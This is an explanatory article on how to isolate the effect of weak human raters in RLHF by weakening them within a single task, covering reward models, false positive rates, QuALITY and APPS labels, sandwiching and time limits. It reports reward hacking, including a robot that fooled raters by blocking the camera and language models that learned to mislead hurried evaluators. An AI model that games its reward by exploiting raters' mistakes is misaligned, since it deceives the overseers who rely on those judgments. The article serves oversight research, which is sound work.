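# Weakening human raters within a single task to isolate the effect of poor oversight

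## What the experiments compare and why the task is held fixed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a formula for one. The raters who judge the outputs make mistakes, so after RLHF a language model may give wrong answers that people accept as right.

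When a model performs badly, weak raters are one possible cause, but the task may also be hard, the training data limited, or the model too weak to do better under anyone's supervision. These causes tend to occur together because people often judge badly on the same kinds of tasks that models do badly. Researchers can isolate the effect of weak raters by keeping the task, the questions and the model the same and changing only how well the raters can judge.

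### How RLHF works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players that had no access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the scheme to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT. They first taught GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. This gave them a starting version of the policy, the model in training that produces the answers. The feedback stage then had three steps.

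The first was to collect judgments. Contractors, 40 of them in all, ranked several answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts.

Next came the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its job is to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The usual formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their survey of the field, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for a prompt x:

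P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm optimises the policy against the reward model. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting policy, because a policy that drifts far enough may produce answers that the reward model overrates.

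No step in this sequence checks whether an answer is true. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the formula gives extra points for confidence, and the optimisation then produces more confident answers.

### Correctness, judgment and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the problem, distinguishes three quantities. True correctness is whether the answer is right. Experimenters check it against gold labels, a record of the right answers that does not depend on the raters under study. Human judgment is whether a person with ordinary limits on time and attention calls the answer right. The training reward is the score the policy receives, usually from a reward model that imitates human judgment, because having a person rate every output would cost too much.

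OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object. It was rewarded because the raters thought it had grasped the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post on a later theory paper, states the general condition that RLHF can encourage bad behaviour if that behaviour can look better to the raters than it is. To address the robot's behaviour, OpenAI's engineers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. This made the raters better at judging the task without changing the task itself, which is roughly what a within-task experiment does under controlled conditions.

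The training reward can also be wrong even where the raters were right. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, so a policy may find outputs that the model scores highly but that look absurd to any person. Gaining reward by exploiting either the raters' errors or the reward model's errors, instead of doing the task, is called reward hacking. Wen and colleagues consider exploiting human errors more harmful, because people can reject an output whose faults they can see.

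### Why two tasks cannot reveal the effect of the raters

Suppose a developer trains one model on school arithmetic, which the raters can check, and on contract law, which they mostly cannot. After training, the model gets 5% of the arithmetic questions and 40% of the legal ones wrong, and people miss half of the wrong answers in each subject. They therefore accept a wrong answer on 2.5% of arithmetic questions and 20% of legal ones. This eightfold difference comes entirely from the model's higher error rate in law, because people catch the same share of errors in both subjects, but it could be mistaken for evidence that poor oversight taught the model to mislead.

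The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters call correct, adjusts for the number of errors, but a comparison between law and arithmetic would still be confounded. Legal mistakes are probably harder to spot than arithmetic ones, whoever trained the model, so the rate could be higher in law even before feedback training. The developer may also have had less legal text to train on, and the policy may have started with lower accuracy in law. Even a perfect rater has little to reward when the policy almost never produces a correct answer.

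How much the starting model matters is clear from an odd result in mathematics, where programs and not people usually supply the reward. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, training a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse. One suspected reason is that Qwen had already met the test in its training data: from 60% of each problem it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers blame a quirk of the training algorithm or point to the strength of the model, and the dispute is open. An experimenter who had tried only Qwen might have concluded that a grader with no knowledge at all is nearly as good as a perfect one. (A grader is whatever scores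 outputs during training, whether a reward model, a program or another model.)

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled version of the same finding. It compares two checkpoints of the same model, OLMo-2, one from the end of its initial training and one from a little later. Both learned from exactly the same stored answers and random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) hypothesizes more broadly that some surprising findings about reinforcement learning depend on how proficient the model already is at the task. None of this work used human raters, but it shows that feedback of the same quality can help one starting model a lot and another not at all, which is reason enough not to change the raters and the model together.

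### The within-task comparison

The alternative is to train the same starting policy twice, on the same questions, with the same algorithm and the same training budget. Competent raters supply the labels for one run. For the other run the experimenter lowers the raters' competence and changes nothing else. The oversight effect is the difference in the trained models' behaviour that this change alone causes. It has two useful forms:

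Effect on errors = error rate of the weakly supervised policy − error rate of the well supervised policy

Effect on false positives = false positive rate for the weakly supervised policy − false positive rate for the well supervised policy

Gold labels determine which answers are wrong. Comparing the two policies' false positive rates requires the same kind of evaluators to judge both policies under the same conditions.

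The two forms can give different results. Suppose both policies err on 30% of questions, but evaluators accept 60% of the weakly supervised policy's wrong answers and 40% of the other's. Weak oversight has then made the policy's wrong answers more convincing, by 20 percentage points, without making the policy less accurate. Suppose instead that the weakly supervised policy errs on 45% of questions and the other on 30%, and evaluators accept 40% of wrong answers from each. Weak oversight has then reduced accuracy without making a given error harder to catch. Only the first result fits the worry that models learn to mislead people.

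Wen and colleagues compared a policy before and after RLHF. This measures the effect of the whole training run, including any faults in how they ran it, rather than the effect of poor oversight alone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, have since argued that much of the reported effect may come from bugs in the training setup. A second run with better raters and the same bugs would have helped distinguish the effect of poor oversight from the effect of the bugs.

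Christiano and colleagues ran an early comparison on fixed tasks. They trained agents on human choices between short clips, on the choices of a synthetic oracle that always picked the clip with the higher true score, and on the true score itself. Across the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, human choices beat training on the true score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. Better labels therefore did not always produce a better agent. The human and oracle conditions also differed in more than competence. The contractors worked at uneven rates, and on one robot task they had instructions to favour an upright posture.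 Those instructions apparently helped the robot more than the simple bonus for staying upright in the true score, which the oracle followed. Each human result also comes from a single run.

Ye and Benton (2026) come closer with language models in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, though they use AI models in place of all the people. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. For each task, they trained the policy against scores from a much stronger "expert" model, and separately against scores from a grader no stronger than the policy. Training against the expert raised the expert's scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training against the weak grader raised the expert's scores by about 3 and 7 points, or 8% and 39% of those gains.

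Within each setting, the shortfall approximates the effect of oversight, measured in expert scores instead of errors. The task and the policy both changed between settings, so the difference between 8% and 39% doesn't show that stories need a good grader more than research plans do. The budgets also differed slightly, because Ye and Benton used the expert to check on the weakly graded runs and kept the checkpoint from just before the expert's scores began to fall. Without that help, the shortfall would probably have been larger.

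### Weak training raters and weak evaluators

An RLHF experiment uses human raters in two roles. Training raters supply the labels from which the reward model learns, and evaluation raters judge the finished policy. Weakening the training raters changes the labels, and therefore the reward model and what the policy learns, whereas weakening the evaluation raters changes only the measurement. Evaluators with three minutes per answer will probably miss more errors than evaluators with thirty, even though both groups judge the same answers.

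Many studies weaken human evaluation without training a model on the resulting judgments. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes and a chatbot's help to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people recruited online questions that require specialist knowledge, and let them consult a version of GPT-4 that answers 75% of those questions correctly. Such studies are good evidence of how people cope with a given model, but they provide no evidence of what the model would learn from people's mistakes.

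The reading and coding study by Wen and colleagues includes training, but its time limits, three minutes for reading and ten for code, applied to the evaluators. One of the two reward models for the reading task was trained on judgments that people made with no time limit, so what the policy learned from that model did not come from hurried raters. A full design would independently vary the competence of the evaluators and of the people whose judgments train the reward model.

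Experimenters have three main ways to lower competence. They can impose a time limit, so that the same people judge using less of the evidence. They can compare novices with experts on the same items. Or they can replace people with synthetic weak labels, made deliberately worse than the gold labels by using a smaller model's judgments, flipping some correct labels or running an incomplete check.

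### Sandwiching

The comparison also needs a suitable pairing of model and task. The model must be able to produce right answers, or experts have nothing to reward, and novices must judge less well than experts, or there is no difference in competence to study. "Sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, works between those limits by using a model that knows more about the task than non-experts but less than experts. Recchia and colleagues consider *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) a forerunner. In it, Irving and Askell argued that training AI to do what people want requires experiments on people.

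Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking whether people with no medical training can get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting clinicians or medical texts. Experts take no part until the end, when they compare the result with a model they have supervised themselves.

Sandwiching is meant to test whether some aid, such as a debate between two models, lets non-experts supervise as well as experts, rather than to isolate the effect of the raters. The gap the aid has to close is still the oversight effect, provided that one model is trained under non-expert supervision and another under expert supervision. Bowman and colleagues dropped that requirement in their own experiment and used an existing answer key in place of the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of an aid by the gap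 between non-expert and expert supervision, but its main test has no expert-supervised arm. That test compares several ways of drawing requirements out of a non-expert, using 37 website projects and simulated users.

Experimenters also need to check that the non-experts really lack expertise. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of their two tasks and excluded one from each task's results. Working without the chatbot, the two excluded participants both beat the model, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the timed stories, while the other participants scored 57% and 49%.

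## Choosing a task with known answers and measuring wrong approvals

A within-task experiment needs a task with trustworthy gold labels, on which a strong rater does well and a weakened rater does measurably worse. The model must also often be wrong, because wrong approvals can only be measured on wrong outputs.

Mistakes in the gold labels also distort the measured false positive rate less when the model makes many errors. In an invented example, each question has two options and 5% of the gold labels are wrong at random. Raters approve 80% of the truly right answers and 40% of the truly wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured false positive rate is 42% instead of 40%. If the model is right 90% of the time, 32% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured rate is 53%. The second rate is further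 off because the more accurate model makes fewer real errors, so mislabeled right answers make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

Wen and colleagues chose a reading task, QuALITY, and a coding task, APPS. A computer can score any number of outputs on either task against known correct results, and people find both tasks hard when they are short of time.

### QuALITY and its labels

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three quarters of the passages are stories, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

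Freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read each passage and wrote questions with four options. Three other people (five for the questions reserved for testing models) then read the whole passage without a time limit and answered the questions. An option became the gold label if it won more than half the votes. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 88.4% of the original 7,620. They also gave each question to people who had less than a minute with the passage. The questions that most of these people got wrong form a subset called HARD, which is about half of the total.

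Each of 367 questions went to three fresh readers, again without a time limit, to find out how well a strong rater does. The majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of all the questions, 97.0% of the easier ones and 89.1% of the HARD ones.

The remaining 6.5% could be mistakes by the fresh readers or mistakes in the labels, and we can't tell which from the vote counts. The writer's intended answer differs from the gold label on about 4% of questions. Both groups of readers were similar people working in the same way, so a misreading that most people share would have been counted as correct. Pang and colleagues paid a bonus for each answer that agreed with the majority. This rewards careful reading when a question is about what happened in a story, but it may reward guessing what other people will think when the question is about what a symbol means. Of the 500 questions they classified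 by hand, 28% called for that kind of interpretation. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 QuALITY questions, reports correcting or deleting some of them because of annotation errors.

Using only HARD questions should widen the gap between strong and weak raters, but these questions also have the least certain labels.

Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the gold answer and the "best distractor", which is the wrong option that untimed readers found most tempting. The policy had to choose one and write an argument for it. The gold label applies only to the choice, so if a policy invents a quotation to support the right option, its output still counts as correct, and an evaluator who spots the invention and rejects the answer counts as mistaken. Blind guessing also gets half of the questions right, so some outputs will count as correct even though the policy had no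 good reason for its choice.

### APPS and its labels

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from coding websites, ranging from counting the vowels in a string to problems from the hardest student competitions. Each problem has unit tests, which pair an input with the output a correct program should produce. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. The half of the dataset reserved for testing has an average of 21.2 tests per problem, while Wen and colleagues report an average of 34 in their experiment.

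Unit tests can reject a correct program or pass a wrong one, and the second error is most likely when there are few tests. Some APPS problems have only two tests, and if the answer is just "YES" or "NO", a program can pass both by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues read 12 programs by one model that had passed both tests on two-test problems, and found that 8 were wrong. They still put the tests' false positive rate below 1%, because they divided those 8 by the 886 wrong programs the model had written for problems with two tests.

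*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) instead measures wrong programs as a share of all passing programs. A small model made 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, and the researchers read one passing program for each of 50 problems it had apparently solved. Of these programs, 60% were wrong. The two figures are compatible because, if nearly everything a model writes is wrong, tests that catch 99% of the wrong programs can still pass more wrong programs than right ones.

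A wrong program that passes every test counts as correct, and so does a rater's approval of it. These programs probably fail only on unusual inputs, and raters are likely to miss those failures too. The measured false positive rate may therefore leave out some of the most misleading outputs.

More tests help if they check different things. The AlphaCode work added tests to a different dataset, CodeContests, and dropped problems with too few tests, which cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Another 42% of passing programs were right but too slow. *AetherCode* (2025) treats the number of tests as a poor guide to their quality. It instead measures how many known right programs the tests accept and how many known wrong ones they reject. Its own tests correctly classify every program collected for this check. Even so, no finite set of tests establishes that a program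 is correct on every input, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*.

Tests can also reject a correct program. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that this never happens in APPS, since its tests come from websites with many users. Evidence from a similar collection, TACO, makes the assumption doubtful. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared TACO's tests with the contest sites' official verdicts and found that the tests rejected about a quarter of the correct programs written by GPT-4o.

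One cause is that many problems have more than one valid output. If a problem asks for any route between two towns and the test stores a single route, a program that finds a different route fails. In He and colleagues' collection of 26,600 problems, a quarter need a special program to judge whether two outputs are equivalent. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that TACO's tests reject about 4% of correct programs on ordinary problems but 17% on problems of this kind, even with a repaired judging program. The tests accept about 15% of wrong programs on both kinds of problem. An experimenter can leave out problems with multiple valid outputs, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does, but this does not help with invalid tests, which *CodeContests+* (2025) found in large numbers in CodeContests.

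When a test wrongly rejects a correct program, a rater's approval of it is counted as a false positive. A rater who has checked only the logic may also approve, in good faith, a program that fails because it is too slow. He et al. found that 30% of the wrong programs from three language models failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the wrong programs written by people. The instructions should therefore state whether speed counts.

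For either task, the experimenter can have an expert recheck a random sample of outputs, including some where the rater and the label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would miss cases where both are wrong.

### Testing whether a task qualifies

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues in effect tested whether two tasks were suitable for this kind of experiment. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other was QuALITY with all four options and the five-minute limit. People answered 100 questions on their own and a different 100 with help from a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

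| | MMLU | QuALITY in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, votes pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

QuALITY passes comfortably because hurried readers did worse than the model, and the model did much worse than people with time to read. MMLU is a closer call because the pooled votes of people working alone matched the model's best score. The 90% score for experts is also an estimate of how a committee of specialists would do, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no actual measurement.

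The gap between the weak and strong raters is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The 93.5% is a majority vote of three readers, which tends to beat a single reader, so it is fairer to compare it with the 50.0% for pooled hurried readers. Excluding one unusually able participant from each task also lowered the scores of people working alone. Neither correction comes close to removing the gap on QuALITY, which is more than 40 points.

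People working with the model did better than either alone, but they also made confident mistakes. When the pooled votes reached the highest confidence level, 19% of the MMLU answers and 12% of the QuALITY answers were wrong. But the participants were choosing their own answers rather than approving or rejecting an answer that a policy had already argued for. To measure the false positive rate, an experimenter needs a pilot in which raters judge finished outputs.

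### How much room current models leave

MMLU is now too easy for the strongest models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8% for experts. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

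The QuALITY leaderboard, kept by NYU MLL, the New York University group behind the dataset, is out of date. Its top entry, from September 2024, is a system built on GPT-4o that scored 83.1% overall and 77.3% on HARD. Models have improved so much since then that the leading ones probably make few real errors on passages this short. Models have improved similarly at contest coding, and APPS is an old and fairly easy benchmark for it.

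Both tasks still work with a small policy. Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, and models of that size still make mistakes. Plesner and colleagues used Qwen3 8B. Before training, it scored 49% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and 54% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with accurate rewards raised the scores to about 90% and 60%. By the end of such a run, the policy would produce few wrong outputs to study on MBPP but many on GPQA. However, a frontier model might mislead people in ways that a small one cannot.

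Experimenters who want to train a stronger policy need a harder task. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists several successors to MMLU, including MMLU-Pro, which has more questions that require reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, on which every model tested did poorly when it came out. In software engineering, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that the best models score 96–97% on SWE-bench Verified but only 43–64% on harder variants. *SynthDocBench* (2026) tests models on long documents that include charts as well as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.5% of its questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 42.3%.

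Such tasks make the other conditions harder to meet. Few people can act as the strong rater for Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 graded the answers in SynthDocBench, so the verdicts depend partly on another model's judgment. Long documents suit an experiment with time limits, since anyone can be a weak rater if the document is long enough. But somebody would first have to measure how well people do when they have time to read the whole document.

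### Four measures

Once the task is settled, every output has a gold label, right or wrong, and a rater's verdict, approve or reject. Besides the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters approve), Wen and colleagues compute three other quantities from these pairs:

- Correctness is the share of outputs that are right according to the gold labels.
- The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters call correct.
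- The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs on which the rater's verdict and the gold label disagree, in either direction.

A fifth quantity, the true positive rate, is the share of right outputs that raters call correct. It links the others:

approval = correctness × true positive rate + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate

evaluation error = correctness × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate

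The table shows an invented example with 200 outputs. One trained model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The other has become more accurate, and raters judge its right and wrong outputs as they did before.

| | Before training | More convincing | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Right outputs approved | 80 | 84 | 96 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 40 | 64 | 32 |
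| Correctness | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 74% | 64% |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% | 40% |

Approval rises in both cases, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would see both models as improvements and prefer the convincing one. Of that model's 14-point gain, 12 points come from wrong outputs and 2 from right ones. A model could also reach 74% approval by getting more outputs right. If 170 of 200 outputs were right, raters who judged as before would approve 136 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for a total of 148.

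The evaluation error rate can also mislead, because it combines approvals of wrong outputs with rejections of right ones. It can stay level while false positives rise if raters also reject fewer right outputs, which tends to happen when they become more lenient across the board. The true positive rate is therefore worth reporting beside the false positive rate. In the example, the true and false positive rates are 80% and 40% before training, and 84% and 64% for the convincing model. General leniency would have pushed up both, but the true positive rate rose by only 4 points while the false positive rate rose by 24, mostly because raters became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

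All these rates depend on what counts as approval. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that an output was correct, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. A wrong answer that moves an evaluator from unsure to 75% confident adds as much to the false positive rate as one that moves an evaluator from 0% to 100%. Publishing the full distribution of confidence ratings would let readers see which of these happened.

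### Comparing the models on questions that both get wrong

In the example, the more accurate model's false positive rate stayed at 40% because the errors it stopped making were of average difficulty for the raters. Real training may well remove the obvious errors first.

Suppose, in another invented case, that 100 outputs are wrong before training. Fifty have obvious errors, and raters approve 20% of them. The other 50 have subtle errors, and raters approve 60% of them, so the overall false positive rate is 40%. Training then corrects 40 of the outputs with obvious errors and leaves every other output unchanged. Raters now approve 2 of the 10 remaining outputs with obvious errors and 30 of the 50 with subtle ones, which raises the false positive rate to 53%. The rate rises because subtle errors make up a larger share of the remaining wrong outputs, even though no output has become more convincing.

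For this reason, Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that the models before and after RLHF both got wrong. In the invented case, that leaves 60 questions, and both models have a rate of 53% on them. The same rule is suitable for comparing a weakly supervised policy with a well supervised one, since better supervision may well correct the easier mistakes.

Comparing the models only on questions that both answer incorrectly excludes every error that only one model makes. These questions are hard enough that both models fail, so the result may not carry over to other questions. If weak supervision creates new and persuasive errors on questions that the other policy answers correctly, the comparison omits them, although they may be its most harmful effect. An experimenter should also report the false positive rate on each model's full set of errors, and treat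 a large difference between that rate and the rate on shared errors as a finding to explain.

When two models get the same question wrong, their answers are also less comparable in coding than in reading. In the two-option version of QuALITY, both models have chosen the same wrong option, and only their arguments differ. In coding, one wrong program may crash at once while the other fails a single test out of 34, and raters will approve the second more often because it is nearly right. A rise in the false positive rate could therefore partly reflect progress on the task. Comparing the share of tests that the wrong programs pass would help show how much of the rise comes from that progress.

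Selecting questions this way also concentrates faulty gold labels. If a label is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will be marked wrong, and the question will be included in the comparison.

Finally, the selection shrinks the sample. Wen and colleagues planned for this when they drew 250 questions for each task. They chose 200 questions that the two models had both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, split about evenly, which yields about 100 shared errors. The other 50 were questions that only one model got right. Because this mix differs from that of the full dataset, they reweighted the verdicts before computing correctness, approval and evaluation error. With 100 shared errors, the difference between false positive rates of 40% and 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, if the verdicts are independent. A sample of this size is large enough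 to detect that 24-point difference, but not to distinguish an effect of 5 or 10 points from noise.

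## Weakening raters with a time limit

The easiest way to weaken raters on a task with known answers is to give them less time. The same people can judge some outputs with a time limit and others without one, so the comparison isn't affected by differences in skill or diligence between two groups of raters. A time limit is also easy to report and replicate. Its effect on the judgments is harder to predict, and a limit that looks strict sometimes makes hardly any difference.

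### What raters do when time is short

Raters with a time limit read less of the text. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. At that pace, a rater can read a sixth to a third of the story in five minutes, a tenth to a fifth in three minutes, and at most a twentieth in 45 seconds.

Raters can partly make up for a time limit by searching the text. When Pang and colleagues tested the QuALITY questions under time pressure, five people answered each one. They read the question and its four options with no time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the story. The story disappeared after 40 seconds, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. The instructions encouraged keyword searches. One question in ten was a "catch question" that anyone making an effort could answer in the time, for example by searching for a quoted line to see who spoke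 it. The raters got 83.8% of the catch questions right, but only 48.2% of the ordinary ones.

The limit therefore left people able to look things up but much less able to answer questions that depend on the whole story. It changed which items they got wrong as well as how many. A policy trained on such labels might learn to be accurate only about what a quick search can confirm.

Time pressure also seems to reduce cross-checking. Bowman and colleagues' participants had no time limit on the exam questions, and they restarted the conversation with the chatbot an average of twice per question, often to see whether it would contradict itself. On the stories, where they had five minutes per question, they restarted it an average of 0.1 times. The tasks differ in other ways, but Bowman and colleagues think the time limit explains much of the difference in how people used the chatbot.

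Raters who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it looks. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question. In one version, the workers saw only the story. In another, they also saw short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and a third version added a written argument for each answer. Only the quotations raised accuracy. But for every ten extra words in an argument, workers chose its answer 1.2 percentage points more often, even though the arguments for wrong answers were about as long as those for right ones. For each extra quotation in the third version, they chose the answer it supported 4.2 points more often.

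All of these workers had a time limit, so the study does not show that hurry made them favour longer arguments. They might have done the same without the limit. Hurried raters may plausibly also rely more on fluent prose and a confident tone, but an experimenter would have to measure that reliance with and without the limit to show this.

### Choosing the limit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, based their time limit on a pilot. They added a round of counterarguments to the earlier design and hired 32 judges, then looked at how long the 16 most accurate took. Three quarters of their judgments took 101 seconds or less when based on the first arguments, and 195 seconds or less when the judges could open the story. The two times add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment.

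That rule is meant to give nearly everyone enough time. To weaken raters, an experimenter can run the same kind of pilot but set the limit well below the median time. The median was 117 seconds for judgments made with the story open, but an unaided reader would need longer, because these judges had already read the arguments and quotations and had to stop after five minutes with the story.

The table compares the time limits researchers have used on QuALITY. Guessing gets 25% of four-option questions and 50% of two-option questions right, so the last column corrects for it: (share right − share right by guessing) / (100% − share right by guessing). If people either know an answer or guess blindly, this is the share of questions they know the answer to.

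| Time limit | Options | Material | Right answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (Pang and colleagues) | 4 | Story | 48.2% | 31% |
| 90 seconds (Parrish and colleagues, one round) | 2 | Story | 63–70% | 25–40% |
| 5 minutes (Bowman and colleagues) | 4 | Story | 48.6% | 31% |
| 5 minutes (Parrish and colleagues, two rounds) | 2 | Story and quotations | 81% | 63% |
| None (Pang and colleagues) | 4 | Story | 91.2% | 88% |

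The range for 90 seconds covers three ways of choosing the wrong option. The 81% leaves out the 8% of judgments in which judges abstained.

Raters with five minutes did no better than raters with 45 seconds. Differences between the raters probably explain part of this. Pang and colleagues chose theirs with a reading test that 45 of 148 applicants passed, and paid them a bonus for each right answer. Bowman and colleagues paid no such bonus, and their results exclude one apparent speed-reader, on whom the limit had little effect. The quotations also made a large difference, because people who had read the whole story had already found the relevant passages. Copying a time limit from another study therefore doesn't ensure the same level of competence.

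Small changes to a time limit may have no effect. In the pilot for the single-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. In the main study, workers typically submitted an answer after 54 to 69 of their 90 seconds, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. An extra half-minute may be of little use when the story takes a quarter of an hour to read. Or people may rush whenever there is a clock, even one that allows two minutes, as Parrish and colleagues suggest. A pilot should therefore compare limits that are far apart, such as one, five and fifteen minutes for a QuALITY story, and include a condition with no time limit.

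Wen and colleagues took their time limits from earlier studies. Their readers used the full three minutes, and their programmers used about nine of their ten minutes. This suggests the limits constrained people, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the limits caused.

### Checking that the limit makes raters worse

The direct way to check a time limit's effect is to have raters judge the same items with and without it. QuALITY's two rounds of checking come close to this, because Pang and colleagues drew on one pool of workers for both. Individual workers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time with no limit, 43 percentage points more often than with a 45-second limit.

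However, the two groups differed in more than time. The untimed workers read one story and answered all 20 of its questions, while the timed workers got a new story with each question. The untimed workers were also offered a larger bonus, 50 cents per question instead of 20. Their votes helped to set the gold labels too, so their accuracy was measured partly against their own answers. This last problem is probably small, since the majority vote of fresh readers also matched nearly all the labels.

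A cleaner check would give each output to two raters, one with the time limit and one without. The experimenter would assign raters at random, pay them the same way and never show anyone the same output twice. If the false positive rate on 200 wrong outputs rose from 20% to 35%, the margin of error on that 15-point rise would be about 9 points either way, small enough to show that the limit matters.

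Checking how raters judge correct outputs is also useful, because a time limit doesn't necessarily make raters more lenient. Some may reject whatever they haven't finished reading, which would lower both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. The effect depends a lot on what raters are instructed to do when time runs out. Pang and colleagues asked for an educated guess and counted a blank as a mistake.

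If the limit is so tight that raters do no better than chance, their labels contain no information. Catch questions, which have obvious answers, help distinguish a limit that is too tight from raters who have stopped trying. In the single-turn debate study, about one task in ten was a catch question, and the median worker got 88.9% of these right, so most workers were evidently making an effort.

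None of these limits applied to raters who label training data, but an experiment on oversight needs one that does. These raters usually compare two answers instead of judging one right or wrong, so the experimenter should calibrate the limit on comparisons. The hurried and unhurried groups should also supply the same number of labels. If the experimenter paid for equal hours instead, a group with 45 seconds per label would produce four times as many labels as a group with three minutes, and the extra data could hide some of the harm from rushing.

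### Timed raters and a model trained only to be correct

A study by OpenAI researchers, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), shows why the result of timed evaluation is easy to misread. It examined how easily people can check a model's reasoning. The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, using a program to compare its final answer with the known one. The reward consisted of this comparison and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. It used neither human judgments nor a model's imitation of them.

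The policy became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions from the starting policy, from this policy after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from policies trained by a second method. Kirchner and colleagues took at most one right and one wrong solution per problem from each policy and dropped problems that yielded only right or only wrong solutions. They assigned the solutions at random while ensuring each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong ones from every policy.

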